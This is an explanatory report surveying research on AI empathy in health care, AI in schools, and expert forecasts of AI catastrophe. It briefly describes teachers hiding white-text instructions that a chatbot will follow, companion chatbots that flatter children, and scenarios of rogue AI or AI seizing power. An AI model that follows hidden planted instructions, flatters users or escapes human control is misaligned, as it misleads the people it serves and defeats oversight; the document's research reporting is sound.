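Some researchers think we should care less about whether empathy is real and more about whether the recipient feels comforted. Two of the three researchers on the Wenger study, Daryl Cameron and Michael Inzlicht, have published an article in praise of empathic AI. Focusing on the recipient makes empathy much easier to study, because researchers can ask people how a message made them feel. But patients may want more than a comforting message from a doctor. Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall (2025), in *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?*, cite research in which lay people tended to define a clinician's empathy by the quality of the whole relationship,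 which is hard to judge from a single message.

### Do AI replies sound more empathetic?

In the best-known experiment, from 2023, John Ayers and colleagues took 195 medical questions posted on a Reddit forum, along with the answers doctors had given there, and used ChatGPT to generate a second answer to each. Health professionals compared the answers without knowing who had written them, and preferred ChatGPT's in 78.6% of 585 evaluations. They rated 45.1% of ChatGPT's answers as empathetic, compared with 4.6% of the doctors', according to Richter, Buszello and colleagues (2026) in *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*.

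The doctors were writing to strangers on a public forum, and their answers averaged 52 words, compared with 211 for ChatGPT's. Length probably explains part of the gap in ratings. When Muthukumar asked 30 people to rate replies to nine scenarios for compassion on a five-point scale, ChatGPT and Claude both scored 4.1 and health professionals scored 2.6, and longer replies usually scored higher. People may take a long reply as a sign that the writer has given them time, as a busy doctor would have, even though a chatbot can produce four paragraphs as easily as one.

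Ruben and colleagues looked at what else differed between the doctors' and ChatGPT's answers, using 65 of the questions from the 2023 experiment. Trained students rated the content of each answer from 1 to 3, without knowing that AI had written half of them. The doctors seemed far more hurried (2.42 against 1.11). ChatGPT offered more reassurance, acknowledged the patient's feelings more, and scored higher on personal attention and active listening (2.41 against 1.56). This last result counts against uniqueness neglect, at least in written answers.

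Ruben and colleagues print one exchange that shows how hard empathy is to score. A 28-year-old was panicking about a possible narrowing of the aorta after reading that people who did not get treatment as infants live to 35 on average. ChatGPT called the anxiety understandable, explained the condition and suggested seeing a cardiologist and perhaps a mental health professional. The doctor pointed out that the average covered people who never get treatment and added, "YOU are not a statistic." ChatGPT's reply was courteous and thorough, but the doctor's was arguably more individual because it addressed the number that had frightened the patient.

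Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht (2025), in *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, compared AI with stronger human writers. In four experiments, a total of 556 participants read short accounts of good and bad experiences, each with one reply from GPT-4 and one from a human. The human replies came from the five most compassionate of ten volunteers in the first two experiments and from five crisis-line responders in the other two. In the second and third experiments, only some participants were told who had written each reply.

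| Human writers | AI's lead in compassion, authors hidden | AI's lead, authors shown | Preferred AI, authors hidden | Preferred AI, authors shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected volunteers (197 raters) | 0.65 points | 0.27 points | 68% | 57% |
| Crisis-line responders (247 raters) | 0.83 points | 0.38 points | 74% | 62% |

AI's leads are on a five-point scale. AI did better against the crisis responders than against the volunteers, which suggests that the responders' skills did not carry over to this task. The responders had trained to help people by telephone, where they can listen, ask questions and stay silent. The raters were also judging replies to someone else's troubles.

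Richter and colleagues combined the results of four studies and found that AI replies scored about one standard deviation higher for empathy than doctors' replies (1.02, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.44 to 1.60). If both sets of ratings follow a bell curve with the same spread, the average AI reply would score higher than about 85% of the doctors' replies. Results varied widely between the studies. In one on inflammatory bowel disease, ChatGPT scored 3.98 out of 5 and the specialists scored 3.95. In another, 1,133 people with multiple sclerosis rated ChatGPT only 1.38 points higher than neurologists on a scale from 10 to 50.

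### The label effect

The label effect is the difference in how people rate the same message depending on whether they are told a human or an AI wrote it. Ruben and colleagues measured it by varying the real author and the stated author separately. Each of 1,454 Americans read one question and one answer, imagined being the patient, and rated the answer's empathy from 1 to 5.

| What participants were told | A doctor really wrote it | ChatGPT really wrote it |
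|---|---|---|
| A doctor wrote it | 2.58 | 3.65 |
| A chatbot wrote it | 2.33 | 3.30 |

Ratings were about one point higher when ChatGPT rather than a doctor had written the answer, and about 0.3 points higher when the answer was labelled as a doctor's rather than a chatbot's. ChatGPT's answers therefore still scored higher than the doctors' when both were labelled correctly, by 3.30 to 2.58. The label mattered somewhat more for trust, where it made a difference of 0.36 points, compared with 0.82 for the real author.

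A weakness of the experiment is that Ruben and colleagues recruited 2,484 people but kept only those who passed several checks, including remembering the stated author. This left 978 people who thought they were reading a doctor's words and only 476 who thought they were reading a chatbot's. If the checks removed more people from the chatbot groups, the remaining participants in the doctor and chatbot groups may not be comparable.

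Other experiments have found the same effect. Wenger and colleagues describe one in which Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024) had people write about a difficult situation of their own. AI replies made them feel more heard than human replies did, but they felt less heard when a reply was labelled as AI-written. According to Ovsyannikova and colleagues, AI and human replies did about equally well when labelled honestly. Rubin and colleagues (2025) gave everyone AI replies and told some people that a human had written them. Those people found the replies more empathetic, but less so the more they suspected that the human had used AI to edit them.

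AI replies that people believed a doctor had written scored highest in the table, so a hospital could raise its ratings by having AI draft messages and doctors sign them. But most patients want to know when AI is involved, and those who found out later that AI had drafted a message might put less trust in the messages their doctor did write.

### Why do people choose a human?

Wenger and colleagues let people choose whether a human or an AI replied to them, a choice that most of this research did not offer. In three of their four studies, participants imagined situations such as arriving to visit their father and learning that he had died in his sleep. They then picked a reply from a deck of cards marked "HUMAN" or one marked "AI", and the labels were true. In the fourth study, participants described six situations from their own lives and later received replies to up to two of them.

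| Participants | Who wrote the human replies | Chose a human | AI's lead in ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 152 online participants | Research assistants | 57% | 0.89 points |
| 196 students | Research assistants | 58% | 0.83 points |
| 195 students | Crisis responders and highly rated volunteers | 62% | 0.18 points |
| 148 online participants, own situations | Online strangers | 58% | 0.26 points |

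People chose a human more often than AI in every study, yet rated the AI replies they received as more empathetic, a result Wenger and colleagues call a paradox. People may choose a human because they want something the ratings don't capture, such as knowing that another person has thought about their loss. The choices may also partly explain the ratings, because people in the fourth study decided which of their situations went to AI and may have kept the hardest ones for a human.

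Participants rated replies more highly when they thought the writer had made an effort, but they thought that AI had made more effort than the humans. This does not fit well with the explanation, given by critics of AI empathy, that human empathy is valuable because it takes effort. Perhaps participants were judging how much work the reply would have taken a person.

The preference for humans was modest, since picking at random would have favoured the human 50% of the time. About a quarter of the participants in the fourth study chose AI for most of their situations. However, the human was always a stranger, and participants might well have chosen a friend or a family doctor much more often.

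### From written replies to patients in care

Richter and colleagues searched for studies up to March 2025 and found ten that met their criteria. All ten concerned written text, none was a randomised trial, and none followed patients over time. Newer models may well write better than those studied, but that would not fill these gaps in the evidence. A patient who has just heard that she has cancer may need someone to notice that she has stopped listening, and an experiment with single written replies can't test whether an AI would notice.

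AI may seem less empathetic in longer exchanges. In the study of inflammatory bowel disease, ChatGPT matched the specialists on single questions but seemed less empathetic in excerpts from consultations with several turns. This is weak evidence because it comes from one subset of one study with an early model.

A warm tone can also hide mistakes. In a German study that Richter and colleagues describe, 64 patients and a group of doctors rated answers to 100 real questions. The doctors judged a few of ChatGPT's answers potentially harmful, but patients rated even those highly, which shows that patients can't use empathy as a guide to accuracy. ChatGPT still gave fewer harmful answers than the human experts did.

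### More time with doctors, or fewer doctors?

Optimists hope that AI will do the paperwork and leave doctors more time for patients. Some evidence suggests that it can save time. In a Chinese study that Richter and colleagues include, GPT-4 rewrote pathology reports in plain language. Patients' comprehension scores rose from 5.2 to 8.0 out of 10, and the time needed to explain a report fell from 35 minutes to 10.

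Whoever runs the clinic decides how to use the saved time. Suppose a doctor sees 12 patients for 20 minutes each, and AI cuts five minutes of paperwork from every visit. She could talk to each patient for five minutes longer, or see 16 patients in the same four hours and talk to each for no longer than before. Participants in *Artificial Intelligence in Patient-Centered Care*, an interview study, feared the second outcome, because many health systems introduce AI mainly to cut costs. Patients may not expect to share in the savings either, since 57% of those in the multinational survey were concerned that AI would make health care more expensive.

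AI can also reach people whom doctors don't. Some of the British patients thought it could make care fairer, especially for people who find medical information hard to follow. Not having to face a human also helps people who are too embarrassed to raise a symptom with a doctor. Of the people whom Pew Research Center (2026) asked about using chatbots for health, 55% had done so to get information quickly and 35% to get information they were uncomfortable talking about.

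But people also use AI in place of a doctor they could have seen. Fox 5 NY's *AI shaping our health care decisions* reports a Gallup poll in which 14% said they had skipped a doctor's visit because of information from AI. Some of those visits were probably unnecessary, but the poll doesn't show how many were needed. Whether a cheap substitute is good for patients depends on what it replaces. A chatbot may greatly help someone who would otherwise wait six months for a therapist, but it may leave someone worse off if their insurer used to pay for a therapist.

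A health system that lets AI replace some appointments could reduce doctors' oversight in stages. Suppose an AI prescribes acne creams from a short list without an appointment. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions afterwards until the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample.

Checking in stages works well for common errors but less well for rare ones. If the AI made a dangerous mistake with one patient in 1,000, there would be about a 10% chance of at least one such mistake among the first 100 patients, and about a 39% chance among the first 500. The reviewers would probably move on to weekly samples without having seen one. That is a good reason to start with acne creams, which are unlikely to do serious harm.

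Such reviews would give patients a human safeguard against errors but would not restore the contact many fear losing. Many people with acne would be glad to skip the appointment, but a few would have used it to mention something more serious, which a physician who only checks the prescription would have no way of knowing.

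## Will AI take the human relationship out of education?

Americans are more pessimistic about AI in education than in health care. In March 2026, 64% told the Quinnipiac University Poll that AI would do more harm than good in education, up from 54% in April 2025. On health care, 45% expected more harm and 43% more good. Many people fear that pupils will stop thinking for themselves and grow apart from their teachers and each other. Controlled trials give some support to the fear about thinking, because pupils who can get answers from a chatbot sometimes do worse once they lose access to it. The evidence on relationships is much weaker and comes mostly from surveys.

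### What Americans expect AI to do to people

In the Pew Research Center report *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society*, Kennedy, Yam and colleagues (2025) asked 5,023 adults whether the growing use of AI would make people better or worse at four things.

| Ability | Worse | Better | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking creatively | 53% | 16% | 16% |
| Forming meaningful relationships | 50% | 5% | 25% |
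| Making difficult decisions | 40% | 19% | 20% |
| Solving problems | 38% | 29% | 15% |

Quite a few people expect AI to make us better at solving problems, but hardly anyone expects it to improve relationships. Adults under 30 are the most pessimistic, with 58% expecting relationships to suffer, compared with about 40% of people aged 65 and over.

Kennedy and colleagues also asked people who rated AI's risks to society as high to explain why in their own words. The most common answer was that AI would weaken human skills and connections. This answer is better evidence of a real concern than responses about a list of abilities, because respondents had to think of it themselves.

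### Do pupils feel less connected to their teachers?

*Hand in Hand* (Laird, Dwyer and Quay-de la Vallee, 2025) reports a survey of American teachers, parents and high-school students for the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil-liberties group. Half of the 1,030 students agreed that using AI in class made them feel less connected to their teacher, and 38% would rather work with AI than with a teacher when they didn't understand something.

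| Uses of AI in the student's classes | Feel less connected to teacher | Would rather work with AI |
|---|---|---|
| None or one | 46% | 25% |
| Two or three | 48% | 38% |
| Four to six | 56% | 52% |

The first result is weaker than it looks, because nearly half of the students whose classes used AI in at most one way still said that it made them feel less connected, and some of them can have had little experience of it. The preference for AI varies much more with use. Students may come to prefer AI as they get used to it, but students who already like AI may also notice more of it in their classes.

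Adults share the worry. About half of the teachers and half of the parents feared that regular conversations with AI would replace students' relationships with adults at school. Ipsos' *NPR Education and AI Survey* (2026) polled 545 teachers that spring, and 65% agreed that AI was hurting students' ability to form real-life relationships. Yet 56% said their students didn't use AI in the classroom at all in an average week, so many of these teachers must have been thinking of homework or life outside school.

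Few teachers expect machines to take their place. Only 20% agreed that AI would eventually reduce the need for teachers, and 68% disagreed.

AI could even give teachers more time for their pupils, and 55% of the teachers that Laird and colleagues surveyed said it did. But the savings are often small. In an Ipsos survey, 22% of teachers who had used AI for work said it saved them at least three hours a week, while 43% said it saved them less than an hour or nothing. Teachers, like doctors, may not spend the saved time on the people in their care.

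The public also seems to dislike the most obvious way to save that time, which is for teachers to prepare lesson plans with AI. Support for this fell from 62% in 2024 to 49% in 2025, according to Education Week (2025). About half of parents and students told Laird and colleagues that a teacher who uses AI in class is not really doing their job. Teachers who use AI to free an hour for pupils may therefore lose some of their respect.

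### How suspicion of cheating damages trust

AI can harm the relationship between teachers and students without replacing either. In the Ipsos poll, 59% of teachers said AI was eroding trust between them and their students. Education Week's *How AI Suspicions Are Undermining Student-Teacher Relationships* (2026) uses a report from Harvard's Center for Digital Thriving to describe how this happens. When the center asked teachers to describe a dilemma they faced over AI, 74% described one related to cheating. Some teachers hide absurd instructions in white text in an assignment, so that students won't see them but a chatbot will follow them if the text is pasted in. Homework apps responded by letting students photograph the page instead.

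The center also interviewed 31 teenagers, who talked about the fear of false accusations. Some had deliberately done worse work so that nobody would think AI had written it. So few interviews can't show how common this is, but they reveal a harm that a survey about cheating would miss and that teachers can't detect from the work itself.

Software for detecting AI writing can't remove the suspicion. If 20 out of 100 essays are AI-written, a detector that catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the honest ones will flag 18 AI-written essays and 4 honest ones. Nearly one in five of the accused pupils will be innocent, and most of those innocent pupils will have no way to prove it.

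Rebecca Winthrop, a lead researcher on a Brookings Institution report about AI and children, says in *The Risks and Rewards of AI in School* (Vilcarino, 2026) that students doubt whether teachers mark work or write assignments themselves. A teacher who punishes students for using ChatGPT and then marks their essays with it will look hypocritical.

Still, AI is probably not the only cause. When Ipsos asked how trust between teachers and students had changed over the past ten years, 49% of teachers said it had got worse, but ChatGPT had existed for only about three and a half of those years.

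### What does a good relationship with a teacher do?

A pupil who likes and trusts a teacher may work harder, ask for help sooner and take criticism better. A teacher who sees the pupil nearly every day may also notice when something is wrong. Researchers have evidence of varying quality for each of these benefits.

Roorda, Koomen and colleagues (2011) combined 99 studies in *The Influence of Affective Teacher–Student Relationships on Students' School Engagement and Achievement*. Pupils who had warmer relationships with their teachers were considerably more engaged in school and did somewhat better academically. These are correlations, and teachers may find it easier to get on with pupils who work hard.

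An experiment can separate the two explanations. Gehlbach, Brinkworth and colleagues (2016), in *Creating Birds of Similar Feathers*, asked 315 ninth-graders and their 25 teachers about their interests and values. They then told the teachers what they had in common with some randomly chosen pupils. Teachers reported better relationships with those pupils, who later earned higher grades. But their own teachers gave those grades, so part of the improvement may have been kinder marking.

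The best evidence that teachers notice when children are in trouble comes from the school closures of March 2020. *Suffering in Silence* (Baron, Goldstein and Wallace, 2020) found that the authorities in Florida received about 15,000 fewer allegations of child abuse and neglect than expected that March and April, a drop of 27%. This was probably because adults at school were no longer there to spot the signs, since children are unlikely to have suddenly become so much safer at home during a pandemic.

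An AI tutor might notice some things a teacher misses, such as a pupil who writes about self-harm at two in the morning. But it can't see a bruise unless a camera is on, and a person still has to act on what it finds.

### The fear that pupils will stop thinking

In the survey Anthropic sponsored in late 2025, 56% of Americans worried about "cognitive dependency", in which people become unable to think for themselves. Only job loss worried more people. Educators were the second most worried occupation, after people in arts and design. In October 2026, 62% of Americans saw a high risk that people would become unable to make their own decisions without AI, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*.

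Anthropic describes the fear of depending on AI as mostly anticipatory. Only about a fifth of the people who worried about dependency said they would feel significant disruption if AI disappeared tomorrow, compared with about a third of those who didn't worry. So the people who rely on AI most are often not the ones who fear dependency. But disruption is a poor measure of whether someone can still think. Losing spreadsheets would greatly disrupt an accountant who still knows how to add, while a pupil who has never learned to build an argument might not miss AI until an exam. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in its conclusion, since it sells the kind of product that people fear depending on.

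About two thirds of students also have at least some concern that AI is harming their critical thinking, according to RAND's *Schools, Cell Phones, and AI* (2026). eSchool News (2026) reports that 75% of female students and 59% of male students said AI harmed critical thinking in RAND's December 2025 survey of more than 1,000 students aged 12 to 29.

Worrying that AI harms thinking doesn't seem to stop students from using it. Between May 2025 and May 2026, the share of American teenagers using AI for homework rose from 40% to 49%, according to EdexLive's *AI use among school students rises, but higher-income families are pulling ahead*. A pupil may think AI is bad for everyone's mind and still use it because her classmates do and they are all marked on the same scale. When RAND's researchers looked at several factors together, parents' belief that AI harms critical thinking also did not predict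 whether they encouraged their children to use it for school. How often parents used AI themselves and whether they thought of it as cheating did predict this.

The Brookings report, published in January 2026, concludes that the risks of AI in children's education currently outweigh the benefits. Its researchers held interviews and focus groups in 50 countries and reviewed hundreds of research articles. According to KIOS's *The risks of AI in schools outweigh the benefits, report says* (2026), they called their work a "premortem" because long-term data do not exist yet. Interviews and focus groups are good for finding possible harms but can't establish how common they are or whether AI caused them.

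Winthrop's most useful distinction is between narrow and open-ended use. She sees benefits when a pupil stuck on a paragraph can ask for a different explanation within checked teaching material. She thinks the damage comes from unrestricted chatbots, which less motivated pupils use to skip the work. Experiments with AI tutors have tested almost exactly this distinction.

### What happened when researchers tested AI tutors?

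*Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial with nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school. The researchers randomly assigned classes to practise mathematics with their usual materials, an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot, or a tutoring version of the same model. The tutoring version had the correct solutions and teachers' advice on common mistakes, and was instructed to give hints instead of answers. After each practice session, all the pupils sat an exam without AI.

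| Compared with pupils who had no AI | Practice, with AI | Exam, without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 48% better | 17% worse |
| Tutoring version | 127% better | About the same |

If a class without AI averaged 60 marks in the exam, a result 17% worse would be about 50. Pupils with the ordinary chatbot often just asked it for the answer, and they did not realise they had learned less. This is good evidence that pupils can mistake finishing an exercise for learning from it.

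The trial covered only four sessions, so it doesn't show that AI causes lasting damage to the ability to think. Pupils who copied from a clever friend would probably have done badly in the exam too. The tutoring version prevented the harm but didn't improve exam results, despite large gains in practice. GPT-4 made many mistakes on these problems. Today's models make far fewer, which could make them better tutors but also gives pupils less reason to check an answer before copying it.

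AI can also assist a human tutor. In *Tutor CoPilot* (2024), Wang, Ribeiro and colleagues studied 900 tutors who taught mathematics to 1,800 American schoolchildren through online chat. Half of the tutors, chosen at random, could ask an AI system for suggested replies and edit them before sending. Their pupils were 4 percentage points more likely to master a topic, and the gain was 9 points for pupils of the lowest-rated tutors. Tutors with the system also taught better, asking more guiding questions and giving away fewer answers.

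In Nigeria, De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues (2025) tested a six-week after-school programme in which secondary pupils used a chatbot under a teacher's guidance. *From Chalkboards to Chatbots* reports that pupils offered a place scored 0.31 standard deviations higher on a test of English, digital skills and knowledge of AI. A gain of that size would place an average pupil above about 62% of the comparison group. But the comparison group had no after-school programme, so some of the gain may have come from the extra lessons and the teacher's attention.

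The most direct challenge to human teaching comes from a study in a Harvard physics course. The 194 students learned one topic in an active class and another at home with a carefully designed AI tutor. For each topic, half the students used the tutor and half attended the class. In *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (2025), Kestin, Miller and colleagues report that the median learning gain was more than twice as large with the tutor. Students also felt more engaged and motivated when using it.

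Of the main findings from these four trials, that last result comes closest to addressing the fear about relationships, but it covers only one lesson, for Harvard students who already knew how to study. Novelty can make almost any new tool motivating for an hour, and a bored 13-year-old may need someone who will notice if he doesn't turn up. The trials measured what pupils learned over a few weeks or months at most. A school could raise its test scores with an AI tutor and still weaken the relationships that keep some pupils coming.

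### Children who confide in chatbots

Laird and colleagues found that 42% of high-school students said they or a friend had used AI as a friend or companion in the past school year. The same share said they or a friend had used it for mental health support, and 19% for a romantic relationship.

The words "or a friend" make these figures hard to interpret. If 10% of students used AI as a companion, and each respondent thought of themselves and four friends, about 41% (1 − 0.9⁵) would know of at least one case. The share of students who use AI this way could therefore be far below 42%. In a March 2026 Quinnipiac poll, only 5% of adults said they had used AI for companionship.

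In *Students Who Turn to AI for Emotional Support Report Worse Mental Health*, Langreo (2026) reports an association that has more than one possible explanation. Chatbots may make students unhappy, unhappy students may look for help wherever they can find it, or both.

Winthrop worries that companion chatbots flatter. A child used to constant praise may find it hard to accept correction from a teacher or a friend. People rate AI messages as highly empathetic in experiments, so it isn't surprising that some children like talking to chatbots, but a good friend sometimes has to say something unwelcome.

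The best-known example is Character.AI, a service that lets people chat with invented characters. It faced lawsuits over the deaths of underage users and announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, as Futurism reported that month in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*. The lawsuits show that the worst outcome parents fear is more than hypothetical, but not how often chatbots contribute to such deaths or how many lonely teenagers they comfort.

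The bankruptcy also exposed a less familiar risk. A child who confides in a chatbot is giving her secrets to a company that may one day have to sell what it owns. In November, 42 state attorneys general objected to a sale of users' chats, according to TechSpot. When Character.AI announced a buyer in early December, it said the transfer would not include the accounts and data of users under 18.

Teachers might be best placed to notice a student withdrawing into these conversations. But only 11% told Laird and colleagues that they had received training or information on what to do if AI use seemed to be harming a student's well-being.

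### Which fears does the evidence support?

The best-supported fear is that pupils learn less when a chatbot does their work. The Turkish trial showed this under controlled conditions, and pupils do use AI this way. Small (2026), in *60% of American Teens Say AI Cheating Is Now 'Normal'*, reports a Pew survey in which 10% of American teenagers said chatbots helped with most or all of their schoolwork. The fear that suspicion of cheating is damaging trust also has reasonable support, since teachers and pupils both describe it, though nobody has measured how much trust has been lost because of AI.

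The trials are evidence against the belief that AI always makes pupils learn less. Its effect depended on whether it gave hints or answers, and pupils learned more when it helped their human tutors. There is little sign so far that AI is about to replace schoolteachers, and most teachers don't expect it to.

The deepest fear, that children will grow up with weaker ties to other people, is largely untested. In August 2026, aiEDU's *K-12 AI Research Atlas* (2026) listed 360 studies of what people think about AI in schools and how schools use it. Of these, 302 relied on surveys and only four analysed data on actual use. More surveys of this kind can measure how many people are worried, but not whether the fear is justified.

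To find out, researchers could introduce an AI tutor in some randomly chosen schools a year or two before others. Besides test scores, they could record attendance, how often pupils ask a teacher for help, and whether each pupil can name an adult at school they would go to with a serious problem. They would need to follow the pupils for several years, because a pupil who doesn't miss having a close relationship with a teacher in the first term may need one badly later, for example if their parents separate. But by then, most of the comparison schools would probably be using AI too.

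## What do AI experts think the risk is?

In mid-2026, the median AI expert on a large forecasting panel estimated a 5% chance that AI will cause a catastrophe this century that kills more than a tenth of humanity. When they assumed rapid AI progress, the median was 10%. Other groups with some claim to expertise have put the chance of human extinction, or of something comparably bad, at anything from 0.12% to 25%. Much of that spread comes from differences in who answers and what they are estimating.

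### Forecasts of a global catastrophe

The Forecasting Research Institute collects predictions and later checks them against events. Its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) gathers monthly forecasts from 339 experts in industry, academia and policy (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). Superforecasters and members of the public also take part.

In the ninth round, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute defined a catastrophe as the death, within five years, of more than 10% of the people alive at the start, which is more than 830 million of the world's 8.3 billion people. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the experts' forecasts for two scenarios. In the slow-progress scenario, AI is still only a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid-progress scenario, it can match or surpass the best humans at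 both mental and physical tasks by 2030. *Bloomberg*, Insider.gr's Greek summary of a Bloomberg article, adds the forecasts that people made without assuming either scenario.

| Median chance of an AI-caused catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Experts, no scenario | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Experts, rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |
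| Superforecasters, no scenario | 0.1% | 0.88% | 2.4% |

The panel judged a catastrophe by 2050 or 2100 to be five times as likely under rapid AI progress as under slow progress, and one by 2030 about twelve times as likely. Optimists and pessimists both said this was because rapid progress leaves society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would ever grow that large, and some expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules first.

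The risk therefore depends heavily on how fast AI improves. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the median expert in the previous round expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI roughly as capable as people in all areas, by 2050. So most of the panel probably considered the rapid scenario, with its 2030 deadline, unlikely. If they are underestimating the pace of AI, as forecasters have before, their 5% is probably too low by their own reasoning.

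Their answers about AGI are hard to interpret, though, because they were asked when more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists, so they had to predict the panel's opinions as well as AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute had already revised its first LEAP report after critics found an error involving this kind of question, as comments on its *Introducing LEAP* describe.

The forecasts also predate the Hugging Face break-in and Coxon's resignation, so the experts might give higher figures now.

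The median expert thought AI would account for most of the danger if progress is rapid. In that scenario, the median estimate was a 15% chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 and a 10% chance of one caused by AI. The institute also calculated AI's share of the total risk for each expert, and the median share was about two thirds with rapid progress and 30% with slow progress. Experts who gave AI a large share argued that it is becoming so involved in every other danger that a catastrophe without it is hard to imagine. Others thought the other dangers were substantial on their own.

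Forecasters had several causes in mind, including engineered pathogens, autonomous weapons, a nuclear conflict that AI helps to escalate, and a rogue AI, so none of these figures is the probability that people will lose control of AI. One of the less worried forecasters thought the most plausible routes to so many deaths would involve human decisions, even if AI played a supporting part. The definition also excludes a future in which AI takes power without killing many people, although that would count as an existential catastrophe.

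### Smaller disasters

Experts think a smaller AI disaster is more likely than not. LEAP's forecasters estimated the chance that, by the end of 2050, AI will cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage. The median was 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters and 35% among the public. Superforecasters were less worried than experts about a global catastrophe, so they evidently expect AI to do serious harm but doubt that the harm will reach hundreds of millions of people.

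Forecasters most often expected such an event to come from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, or from cyberattacks. Military systems came next, followed by transport accidents and deliberate use of AI as a weapon. The experts' median estimates were a 62% chance that such an event happens at all and, if it does, a 25% chance that it happens by 2031. Multiplying the two gives a rough chance of 16% by that year.

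Some of the dangers the experts foresaw would not necessarily kill anyone. The median expert gave a roughly 25% chance that, if AI progressed rapidly, two of the eight democracies among the world's ten biggest economies would become authoritarian by 2040. This is close to the concentration of power that LeCun and Altman fear.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Valiaveedu and colleagues, 2026) reported much higher near-term estimates than LEAP, whose experts gave a 0.3% chance of a catastrophe by 2030. The study used the Delphi method, in which experts answer, see a summary of the group's answers and can then revise their own. The 272 experts judged that, on current trends, 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk each had at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years, according to MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*. The highest figure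 was 21.5%, for AI with dangerous capabilities.

Most of the difference comes from the definitions. Saeri and colleagues defined a catastrophe as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or "civilizational-scale intangible impacts", according to Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026). A cyberattack that killed nobody could therefore qualify.

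Even so, the Delphi panel seems more pessimistic than LEAP's experts. If the 18 risks were independent and each had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe within five years would be 85% (1 − 0.9¹⁸). The risks overlap heavily, so the real chance should be lower, but it can't be lower than the 21.5% for the most dangerous one. That is higher than the 16% that LEAP's experts gave, in effect, for an event that might kill as few as 50 people. Perhaps the panel counted many intangible harms that LEAP's definition excludes.

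### A survey of 2,778 AI researchers

The most quoted figure comes from an older survey by AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley. In October 2023 it questioned 2,778 people who had published at six leading AI conferences and journals. The survey, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, randomly gave each person one of three questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment".

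| Cause in the question | Median | Share who said at least 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 5% | 47% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 5% | 41% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 10% | 51% |

These answers look inconsistent, because losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could end humanity, so it can't be more likely than all of them together. But 51% and 47% are close enough for chance to explain the difference. Many people answer in round numbers, so the median jumps from 5% to 10% once slightly more than half of them say 10% or more.

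Scher, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, told TVW that the median view in this survey was "something like a 10% chance that this technology kills us all". The 10% figure matches the median answer to only one of the three questions, the one about control, and all three also covered futures in which humanity survives but permanently loses its power.

Kestin and Soares note that the mean for the question about AI advances in general was 16.2%, more than three times the median. Campaigners on either side can therefore quote the figure that suits them. If five researchers answered 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 63%, the median would be 5%, the middle answer, but the mean would be 16.2% because one very worried person pulls it up. If that person moved from 63% to 93%, the mean would rise to 22.2% and the median would stay at 5%. The median describes a typical researcher, while the mean is the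 better figure for someone who thinks each of the five is equally likely to be right.

All participants also estimated the chance that machines able to do every task better than people would have an "extremely bad" long-run impact, such as human extinction. The median was 5%, as in 2016 and 2022, while the mean fell from 14% in 2022 to 9% in 2023. Most researchers (68%) thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of this group still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. More than half of those who answered another question thought that people's concerns about AI risk were largely or almost entirely due to misunderstandings of AI research, though a researcher can believe this and still see a 5% chance of disaster.

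Like the public, researchers worried about much besides extinction. Of 11 scenarios, the spread of false information worried the most of them, with 86% saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern. When Grace and colleagues ranked the scenarios by extreme concern alone, a catastrophe from a powerful AI with badly set goals came seventh, and people spending less time with other humans because of AI came eighth.

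### How far can we trust the 5%?

Only 15% of the researchers whom AI Impacts contacted took part in its survey. A reader commenting on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) argued that researchers who aren't worried about AI may not have opened the survey, which would make the results too alarming.

Katja Grace, who led the survey, answers this objection in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and about 95% of those who answered any question reached the end, so few people can have quit in protest at the questions about extinction. Her best argument is that the median was also 5% among respondents who said they had thought little or very little about the social impact of machines smarter than humans. These respondents had no strong concern to draw them to the survey, so the result is unlikely to come from worried researchers taking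 part in disproportionate numbers. Researchers irritated by the subject may still have stayed away, and nobody knows what they would have answered.

People may also write "5%" when they mean something far smaller. In a 2023 study, members of the public gave a median of 5% for the chance of human extinction by 2100. According to *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel”* (2025), the median was 1 in 15 million, or 750,000 times lower, when the researchers gave examples of rare events, such as being struck by lightning, and asked for answers in the form "1 in X".

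This is a good reason to distrust ordinary people's percentages for rare events, but a weaker reason to dismiss AI researchers' percentages. Grace points out that the effect has appeared only once, and that many researchers gave 10% or more and can hardly have meant one in a million. Superforecasters, who have more practice with small probabilities, also give figures far above 1 in 15 million. The lightning examples may have pushed people's estimates too low.

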